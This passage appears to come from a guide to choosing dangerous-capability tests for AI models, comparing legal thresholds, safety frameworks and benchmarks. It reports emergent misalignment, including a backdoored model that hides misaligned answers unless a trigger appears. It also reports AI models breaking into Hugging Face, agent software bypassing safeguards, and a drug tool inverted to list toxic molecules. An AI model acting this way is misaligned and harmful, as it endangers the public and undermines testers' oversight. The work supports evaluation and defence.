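The compute figures may change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold this year and had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Its source was an internal note seen by the news service MLex. At the end of July, Mayer Brown still gave 10²³ FLOP as the figure for general-purpose models.

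### California's threshold and a definition without one

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

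Unlike the Commission's criterion, SB 53 has no exception to cover a capable model below its compute threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the law, whatever it can do. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim for a legislature, but a small company's model can be just as useful to an attacker as a large company's. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

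The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialised domains, along with the agents and robots built on them. It sets no fixed threshold for parameters or compute, and treats the boundary as moving with the tools and permissions people give a model. It is a research report with no legal force, and its contributors include researchers from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries.

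Including specialised domains fixes a real omission in the two laws, but applying the definition requires already knowing a good deal about what a model can do, which is what the tests are meant to find out. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and EU law relies on this by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. An evaluator can use both the definition and the compute thresholds. High compute is enough reason to test a general-purpose model broadly. Low compute is no reason to skip a model, so below the thresholds the evaluator has to run a few quick tests to decide whether it needs broad testing.

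### Three models with similar compute

The definitions differ most on models in the middle of the range. The three examples below are the Commission's hypothetical transcription model; Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on about nine trillion units of data; and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model that Alibaba released in 2024. The compute figures for Evo 2 and the Qwen model come from the rule of thumb above.

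| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU guidelines | SB 53 | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Meets the criterion, but too narrow to count | Outside | Unlikely to count, though it may lead its field |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | about 2 × 10²⁴ | Generates no language, so probably outside | Outside | Counts if it leads its field |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 4.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk | Outside | No longer at the frontier |

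The compute figures are within a factor of five of each other, yet the three models need very different tests.

The transcription model needs almost no dangerous-capability testing if it can only transcribe. An evaluator should check this, because a developer can build a transcription product either by training a model from scratch on recordings and their transcripts or by adding an audio input to a general language model and instructing it to write down what it hears. Only a model built the first way is limited to one task, like the chess engine. To tell which kind it is, an evaluator can look at how the model was built and play it a recorded question, which a general language model may answer instead of transcribing.

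The DNA model's inputs and outputs are as restricted as the transcriber's, and nobody needs to test it for phishing or hacking. But it could cause severe harm in its one field, so it needs thorough tests there. The guidelines include no example of such a model. The Commission's reasons for singling out language hardly apply to it, even if a string of DNA letters counts as a kind of text, because a model can't hold a conversation or explain a plan in DNA.

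Coding models are mostly general-purpose models. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing to train Qwen2.5, a general language model, so it started with whatever Qwen2.5 had learnt from its wider reading. It also takes instructions in ordinary language and can do many other jobs by writing code. Cyberattack and automated AI research are the obvious hazards to test, but the transfer studies are a reason to include long tasks in other fields as well. A leading coding model therefore needs the same range of tests as a leading general-purpose model. For a model as old as Qwen2.5-Coder, an evaluator could reasonably run a short set of tests and go further only if the results were surprising.

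### Specialised biological and chemical models

A DNA model learns from genetic sequences by predicting what comes next, much as a language model learns from text. Other biological models predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins for a given purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what these models can do and cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released nearly as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

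The analysts who made that count assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers were not holding back the riskier tools. This makes it more important to evaluate such tools before release.

In the best-known demonstration of what DNA models can do, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-studied phage and tested nearly 300 designs in the laboratory, of which 16 produced viable phages. A success rate of 5 or 6% is impressive, because a genome works only if all its parts work together. But since most of the designs failed, a person without a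 laboratory could not have told which 16 would work.

The result is some distance from a weapon. Phages don't infect people, and a separate analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that the viable genomes Evo 2 could produce stayed close to known sequences. They also report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. They set out a rough order of difficulty that an evaluator can use as a scale:

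1. Predicting the structure or function of a biological molecule
2. Improving an existing sequence
3. Designing a working protein
4. Generating a gene or a group of genes
5. Generating a sequence as long as a genome
6. Producing a viable organism
7. Producing an organism with hazardous properties

The phage work reached the sixth step, for a very simple virus. The description "can design biological sequences" fits every step from the second upwards, so a test result that establishes only this is of little use in judging danger. Whether a sequence is new doesn't determine whether it is dangerous either, since most new sequences are harmless and a known one can be dangerous. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to concentrate on the capabilities associated with large-scale harm.

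Testing a specialised model only for its intended use can miss dangers within its own field. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described how a drug discovery company examined ways its AI software could be misused. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers changed it to favour them, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some of them known chemical weapons agents and others new.

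The team designed the molecules on a computer but made none of them, and the predicted toxicities may be wrong. Making and handling such substances would still be a serious obstacle. But producing the list required no capability outside chemistry. The program's ability to predict toxicity could be used to avoid poisonous molecules or to find them, so an evaluator who checked only whether it proposed safe drugs would have rated it well.

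Further training can also extend what a specialised model can do. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data as a precaution. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Recognising a variant is much easier than designing one, but the result still shows that once others have a model's parameters, its developer can't treat gaps in the training data as proof that the model lacks a capability. An evaluator of an open model therefore has to consider what it could do after others retrain it.

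Chan and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to make general-purpose models behave safely transfer poorly to biological models. A language model can learn to refuse a request it recognises as harmful, but a DNA model is given only a sequence to continue, with no statement of what the user wants. Counting refusals, a common test for chatbots, is therefore of little use for biological models.

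### General agents that operate specialised tools

For a long time, using a specialised biological model usually required understanding both the biology and the software. This limited the danger from these tools, but the limit is weakening because general-purpose models can now operate many of them.

Chan and colleagues describe several examples from legitimate research. ChemCrow combined GPT-4 with specialist chemistry software and a robotic laboratory to plan and carry out syntheses. CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents for gene editing, helped junior researchers run successful experiments. On the ABC-Bench benchmark, every agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. In three laboratory checks, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA.

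Suppose a harmful project has three steps, the second of which is a difficult design problem. A general model succeeds at the first and third steps 80% of the time but at the second only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole project in about 3% of attempts. A specialised tool solves the design problem 60% of the time but can do nothing else. Neither looks alarming when tested separately, but if the general model can operate the tool, the combination succeeds in 38% of attempts. These numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic, and an evaluator might cite a low score on the hardest step as evidence that a general model is safe.

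The calculation also assumes that the agent always uses the tool correctly. If it does so only half the time, and fails at the design step otherwise, the figure falls to 19%. Testing the agent and the tool separately doesn't measure how well the agent chooses a tool, prepares its input and interprets its output. The agent's surrounding software can also weaken safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite BioVeil MATRIX, a study of AI agents in biology, as a direct demonstration that this software can let an agent give help that the underlying model would restrict.

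So the evaluator of a leading general-purpose model should test it together with specialised tools. Testing it with all 1,107 is impractical, but the strongest openly available tool for each hazardous step would be enough. The maker of the general model is best placed to do this, because many research groups that build biological tools have no access to unreleased general models. When someone publishes a much better design tool, earlier conclusions about the general model may no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed.

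### When a fine-tuned model can rely on its parent's tests

Most models that businesses use are modified versions of a few large ones. Testing every version from scratch would be wasteful, and the law doesn't require it. The Commission treats any changes a provider makes to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep assessing it. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

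A third of the original compute is a high threshold. If the shop's contractor fine-tuned a model on 50 million tokens of old customer conversations, and the model's maker had trained it on 15 trillion, the contractor used about one part in 300,000 of the original compute. Even an outside company that turned Qwen2.5 into a coding model might have stayed just below the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and the coding version on about 5.5 trillion more, which is 31%. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy duties.

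The rule is a clear and easy way to assign legal responsibility, but it is a weak guide to whether a model has become more dangerous, because it measures only the amount of training and not the subject matter. A small amount of data on a hazardous subject could matter more than trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

The EU's Code of Practice has a better test for its signatories, in the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which will usually have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer has to meet three conditions for each risk:

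- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference, for instance in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk.

The exemption relaxes the developer's duties. For example, the developer does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. It still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks.

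A weakness of the benchmark condition is that a fine-tuned model may score lower because it follows instructions less well, while keeping the knowledge that makes it dangerous. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their imitation-trained model. An evaluator who sees a drop should therefore check that the model understood the task before concluding that it lost the skill.

Relying on the parent model's capability tests is well justified when the parent's evaluator estimated what people could do by training the model further, because the contractor's version then falls within the range the evaluator examined. It is not justified if the new training data covers a hazardous field, if the contractor adds powerful tools, or if the evaluator tested the parent only as a finished chatbot.

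### How narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour

Behaviour is less likely than capability to carry over from a parent model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

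In one control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class. The resulting model showed no such misalignment, so the insecure code alone was not the cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have passed it.

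In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in smaller models, with as few as half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it, which is encouraging for a developer who has noticed the problem.

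These findings concern models' propensity to cause harm and don't show that narrow fine-tuning gives them new dangerous skills. The researchers also chose questions that would reveal the effect, and most companies don't train their assistants on sabotaged code, so the percentages don't mean that one in five customer-service bots would turn hostile.

They do show that a parent's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about its descendants. Six thousand short pieces of code come to a few million tokens at most, far less than a third of GPT-4o's training. The Code's wording leaves a gap here too, since a developer that hasn't tested for a change in propensity won't know of one. The shop's contractor can rely on the maker's results for hacking skill, but should test for itself how the finished assistant behaves, especially because the assistant can issue refunds.

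### A procedure for choosing the tests

An evaluator can work through the following questions in order. Most models need only a few of them.

1. **Where did the model come from?** If it descends from a general-purpose model, treat it as general-purpose, whatever its product name, and go to question 3. If its developer trained it from scratch on one kind of data, go to question 2. If nobody will say, assume that it is general-purpose.
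2. **Is it as narrow as it looks?** Try a few tasks outside its field, using the widest access that a realistic user or thief could get. If it does several of them competently, treat it as general-purpose. If it doesn't, go to question 4.
3. **Has someone already tested the same model or its parent broadly?** If not, and the model is near the frontier or above a legal compute threshold, test it across all the main hazards. For a weaker model, start with a short set of tests in each hazard and expand any that give a worrying result. If someone has tested it, go to question 5.
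4. **Could the model's own field contribute to severe harm?** For chess or transcription the answer is no, and ordinary quality tests are enough. For biology or chemistry, test the model thoroughly within its field. Include uses that reverse its normal purpose and, if others will hold the parameters, the effects of further training.
5. **Do the earlier tests still cover this version?** Reuse the capability results if the earlier evaluator allowed for further training, the new data avoids hazardous fields, and the model has gained no powerful tools. Otherwise, repeat the tests that the change affects. In either case, test propensity and safeguards again on the finished version.
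6. **What could people combine it with?** Test a leading general-purpose model with the strongest available specialised tools. For a hazardous specialised model, check whether a general agent can operate it for a user who couldn't do so alone.
7. **What would reopen the decision?** Write down the events that would make the answers out of date, such as new training, wider access, the release of the parameters, or a better specialised tool, and name the person who will watch for them.

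## Choosing the hazards to test and turning them into tasks

An evaluator who has decided to test a model for all the main hazards must also decide which hazards those are. OpenAI, Meta and the European Union have each published a method for choosing them. Their lists all include cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons but differ on manipulation, nuclear weapons and loss of human control. The evaluator must then turn each hazard into tasks that a model can pass or fail. The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of hazard, because a model may look dangerous on one task and harmless on another for the same hazard.

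### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for testing and protecting its most capable models. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, and measures it before every release the framework covers, if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
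3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021) would not allow the outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

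OpenAI considers that three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It puts five more in a second group, Research Categories, where it is still working out the threats and how to measure them. These are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly in tests, surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

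OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in the second group, even though few harms are more severe than a nuclear explosion. It gives two reasons: much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which prevents the company from studying the subject fully, and fissile material and specialised equipment are very hard to get.

It makes sense to let only measurable hazards hold up a release, since a developer can't act on a threshold it can't check. But measurability would be a bad rule for deciding what to investigate, because evaluators would leave out the hazards they understand least. OpenAI's second group is a reasonable answer, as long as the research gets done.

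The fifth criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives similar reasons for singling out certain risks, including that their effects could be immediate or irreversible. In the same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A long campaign of political manipulation could do great damage without producing a disastrous event, so an evaluator who adopts OpenAI's criteria will probably miss such harms.

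### The baseline for "net new"

Whether a risk counts as new depends on what the evaluator compares the model with. A baseline of 2021 tools stays fixed as models improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, instead compares Beam with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It concludes that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial relative to that model. This kind of baseline moves as open-weight models improve.

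That comparison helps determine whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous today, but not whether Beam can help someone make a weapon, because the older open model might already do so. Small gains also compound. If each of five successive models helps a novice 10% more than the one before, every developer can call its own gain small, yet the fifth model helps 61% more than the model they all started from. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting both comparisons.

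OpenAI's framework does let competitors affect its decisions, but at a later stage. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI promised to revise the framework after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, calls for an approach that extends beyond the current framework and brings monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day, notes growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals.

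In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that a framework for safety cases was in progress. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company isolates, monitors and reviews its models at each stage. These changes concern how OpenAI controls its models more than which hazards it tests for, and the five criteria of April 2025 appear to still be in force.

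The July break-in is a good reason to reconsider how OpenAI's framework classifies long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. The models did something close to that in the break-in, yet the framework lists long-range autonomy only as a Research Category. The damage was far below OpenAI's level for severe harm, but it is now hard to dispute that this capability could plausibly lead to such harm.

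### Meta's method of starting from outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a catastrophic outcome that Meta wants to prevent. Meta's staff, with outside experts where appropriate, then describe threat scenarios, which are causal paths that could lead to that outcome. For each scenario, they identify the capabilities a model would need and choose evaluations to estimate how much the model could contribute.

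One of Meta's cyber outcomes is an attack that causes large-scale casualties or financial loss and that AI has made much easier or cheaper. In the matching scenario, an attacker breaks into an organisation with security typical of its kind and holds its data to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. The enabling capabilities include running a whole intrusion without triggering alarms, writing personalised phishing emails at massive scale, and mapping a complex network faster than a professional could.

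Meta starts with outcomes because, it argues, they change less than capabilities do. A list of dangerous skills written in 2023 might not have mentioned operating biological design software, but a list of outcomes would already have included the harm that skill could contribute to. The method also picks up harms that seem too ordinary for a list of catastrophes. Meta includes scams, for example, because a system that ran tens of thousands of fake accounts and moved the proceeds between banks could cause very large losses.

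Meta uses four criteria to decide which outcomes to include. They are close to OpenAI's, except that Meta has no separate criterion for measurability. In practice Meta still requires it, because it counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define a scenario it can simulate.

Loss of control doesn't fit the method easily, because nobody can list all the harms that might follow if people could no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework's current version in April, presents this area as a new addition. Meta therefore treats the failure of a control as the outcome, and considers two such failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. This is a clever simplification, since many different disasters could happen only after one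 of these failures.

The framework is weaker at linking scenarios to tests. One enabling capability for a low-skilled attacker is graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry. Leading models already score highly on tests of such knowledge, so these tests would flag nearly all of them and do little to identify the dangerous ones. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from checking whether its tests match those steps.

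### The EU Code's search for risks

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to first list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer draws on research, records of past incidents and what it knows about similar models, then decides which of these risks are systemic. Regardless of what it finds, it must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must then write scenarios for these four risks and any others it judged systemic.

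| Hazard | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Meta's framework | EU Code's fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Included | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Not included | Included |
| Manipulation | Left out | Not included, apart from mass scams | Included |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Included as a route to loss of control | No separate entry |
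| Loss of control | Related abilities under research | Included | Included |

A fixed list ensures that a developer considers a hazard, but the developer may still not test for it. To meet its duties in Europe and California, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers all four of the Code's hazards, including manipulation, and applies to single incidents as small as those with just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For manipulation, however, OpenAI defines no capability levels. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

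OpenAI may be right about influence campaigns, which are easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from one model's answers. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and it can't cover a model that people run on their own computers. Testing persuasion before release would at least help the monitoring team judge how much to worry.

The search is meant to keep companies from testing only the hazards on the Code's list. It has had no visible effect at OpenAI, whose published list contains exactly the four hazards the Code specifies.

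### What developers promise to look for

SaferAI, a non-profit, has examined whether other companies do better. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

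The median score for identifying risks was 16%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion in that area would have scored 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattack, and described no process for detecting others.

The study assessed written commitments, so a company that explores its models thoroughly without promising to do so would score low. The researchers also focused more on whether commitments existed than on how good they were, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some frameworks have changed since, including Meta's in April 2026. Meta now commits to periodic exercises in which experts look for new outcomes and scenarios, and admits that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

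Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies do, could lower standards across the industry. Beam's comparison with an open model could have the same effect.

An evaluator can combine the three methods by using OpenAI's criteria to decide what should hold up a release, Meta's outcomes to organise the work, and the Code's search to check for hazards missing from the list. It would also help to publish the hazards the evaluator considered and rejected, with a reason for each. A reader who sees "manipulation: rejected, no reliable test" will know why manipulation was left out and won't assume that the system was found safe in that respect.

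### From a hazard to a task in six steps

The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as moving from a broad catastrophe to specific outcomes that AI might contribute to. An evaluator can do this in six steps, specifying in turn the outcome, the actor, the stages of the attack, the bottleneck, the proxy task and the baseline. The example here is ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. All the numbers in the example are invented.

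"Cyberattack" is too vague an outcome to test. A specific outcome would be criminals shutting down the computer systems of 40 hospitals in the same week. The number matters because criminals have shut down individual hospitals without AI, so the evaluator wants to know whether a model would help them shut down many at once.

The actor is a criminal group of five people who together work 200 hours a week. They have some hacking experience and can buy stolen logins and ready-made ransomware. An intelligence agency would need less help than this group, and a beginner would get stuck much earlier, so each would require a different test.

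For each hospital, the group has to obtain an ordinary employee's login, get from that employee's computer to the machines that control the network, lock the files and collect the ransom.

The second step is the bottleneck because it takes a skilled person about 20 hours per hospital, while the group can do the other steps quickly or buy what it needs for them. With 200 hours of skilled work a week, the group can attack ten hospitals a week. If 60% of the attempts succeed, it shuts down six. An evaluator can find the bottleneck by asking people who investigate such attacks where the criminals spend their time.

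For a proxy task, the evaluator builds a practice network for a fictional company, cut off from the internet, with the level of security hospitals usually have. The model receives an ordinary employee's login and has to read a harmless text file that only an administrator can open. This tests the skill at the bottleneck without using ransomware or involving a real hospital.

For the baseline, the evaluator gives the same network to people about as skilled as the criminals, with their usual tools but no AI model, and records how often they succeed and how many hours they spend. The evaluator then runs the task with the model. Suppose people succeed in 60% of attempts, as before, and the model succeeds in only 40% but needs two hours of human supervision per attempt.

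The group was short of skilled labour, so the number of hours the model saved mattered more than its success rate. With the model, 200 hours are now enough for 100 attempts, and at a 40% success rate those attempts would succeed at 40 hospitals. Judged by success rate alone, the model would look harmless because it succeeds less often than the people do.

CSIS recommends that evaluators also record which constraints remain after the model has removed one. Suppose the group can buy only 12 suitable logins a week. If it left every attempt to the model, it would shut down about five hospitals, one fewer than before. The supply of logins is now the main constraint, so the evaluator should next test whether the model can help obtain them. CSIS also wants evaluators to consider whether the same capability helps defenders. It might here, because a hospital could use the model to find the weak points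 in its own network before attackers do.

The evaluator still has to decide how much of the work the proxy task should include. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark built from software flaws, divides each of its 430 tasks into three phases, which gives 1,290 tasks in total. In the three phases, the model analyses the flaw, writes a proof of concept (a short program that demonstrates the flaw), and writes an exploit. The benchmark scores each response by how much work it saves an attacker.

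The division matters because a model can be good at one phase and poor at the next. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, so a test of analysis alone would have overrated it as an attacker. If it had been tested only on exploits, the results would not have shown how close it was to being a capable one.

### How the choice of task changes the answer

Biology and chemistry offer a good comparison, because researchers have tested knowledge, computer work, the writing of protocols and laboratory work separately.

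The simplest test is a multiple-choice quiz, such as the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for which the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use in Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is closer to real work. It compared novices with and without language models on computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The third kind is the protocol-writing study that CSIS cites, and the fourth is the 153-participant laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

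| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice chemistry questions (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | Several models against random guessing | 58.6% to 78.2% correct, against 25% |
| Biology tasks on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use in Silico Biology Tasks*) | Novices with and without models | 4.16 times more accurate with models |
| Writing a protocol to recover a virus (CSIS) | Non-experts with a model or only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
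| Multi-stage laboratory procedure (Hong and colleagues) | Participants with and without a model | 5.2% completed it with a model, 6.6% without; no significant difference |

The studies used different models and different people, so the tasks don't explain all of the difference in results. Still, the second row alone would lead a reader to a very different conclusion than the fourth alone.

Some of these numbers are smaller or less certain than they sound. Odds compare successes with failures, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the figure would imply about 34% in the group with a model, and if 50% had, it would imply 82%.

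The laboratory trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable most participants to complete the whole procedure, but it is weak evidence against a moderate effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people finished with a model and five without. With so few finishers, even doubling the number from five to ten would probably not have been statistically significant. Counting how many stages each participant completes would help detect smaller differences in such a trial, because far more people get partway than finish.

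In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. A trial with beginners can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user, or a model acting alone, could do. Four benchmarks had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

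Which of the four results is most relevant depends on the threat model. If the main obstacle is a novice's lack of laboratory skill, it is the laboratory trial. For a group that already has trained staff and needs help with planning or data analysis, the computer-based tasks may be more relevant, although the participants in that study were novices. The chemistry quiz is useful mainly for ruling out dangerous capability. A model that scored close to 25% would probably lack the knowledge to help much, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model would help.

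### DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a more recent chemistry test with 600 questions. It comes from Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, and CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards and evaluation. The questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts compiled them, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

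According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a useful or harmful material.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dual-use. They showed no tendency to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected one.

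DualChem therefore produces at least two scores that an evaluator should keep separate. Accuracy is evidence about capability, and whether the model answers is evidence about safeguards and propensity.

Sehwag also said the researchers wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The results FedScoop reports don't measure that, because DualChem's accuracy scores come from models answering questions on their own. To measure uplift, Scale would need to give the questions to two groups of novices, one with a model and one without.

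### Whether a test measures what its name claims

The gap between what DualChem's accuracy scores measure and what "uplift" means is a problem of construct validity. Raji and colleagues found that broad benchmarks lacked this validity. A construct is something evaluators want to know about but can't observe directly, such as an AI system's ability to help a novice make a chemical weapon, so they have to infer it from quiz answers, programs or laboratory results.

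The inference can go wrong if the test leaves out part of the capability, as a written quiz leaves out laboratory work. It can also go wrong if something besides the capability affects the scores. For example, a model may get a question right because it saw the answer in training, or wrong because it refused to reply or misunderstood the format.

Both problems could affect the chemistry quiz in the Beam report. The report warns that the quiz doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting. The questions are also public, so they may be in models' training data. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said that models tend to overfit to widely distributed tests, and gave this as a reason for keeping DualChem's data private.

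Evaluators can check construct validity in several ways:

- Give the test to people whose skill is already known. If experienced chemists do no better than first-year students, the test is not measuring skill at chemistry.
- Test the same capability in another format. If a model is excellent at multiple-choice questions and hopeless when it has to write its own answers, the first score probably reflects recognition or guessing.
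- Change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. A large change in the score means that the test is partly measuring the model's reaction to that detail.
- Compare the score with performance on the nearest safe version of the real task. For protocol writing, an evaluator could check whether the people who write the best protocols for a harmless procedure also do best when they carry it out.

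The last check is the most informative and the most expensive, so evaluators will often have to do without it. They can then at least give the result a more modest name. The Beam figures can support a claim about "accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry", but not one about "chemical-weapons capability".

### Signs that a set of tasks is too narrow

A test can have thousands of questions and still cover very little. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models on chemical and biological hazards, is unusually open about this. It sorts its material into 18 classes by content, and 3,469 of its 3,773 knowledge questions (92%) fall into two classes of general biology and chemistry. Two other sets, with 298 scenarios and 200 harmful requests, cover more operational subjects. An evaluator who used only the knowledge questions would test very little about the steps that lead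 to a weapon.

Averages can also hide gaps. Only three of the 200 harmful requests concern chemical warfare agents. If a model answered those three in full and refused the rest, its overall rate of harmful answers would be 1.5%, which looks reassuring. Evaluators should report results for each class of hazard and add requests to any class that has only three.

Another warning sign is a task that every model passes or every model fails. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The paper found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks.

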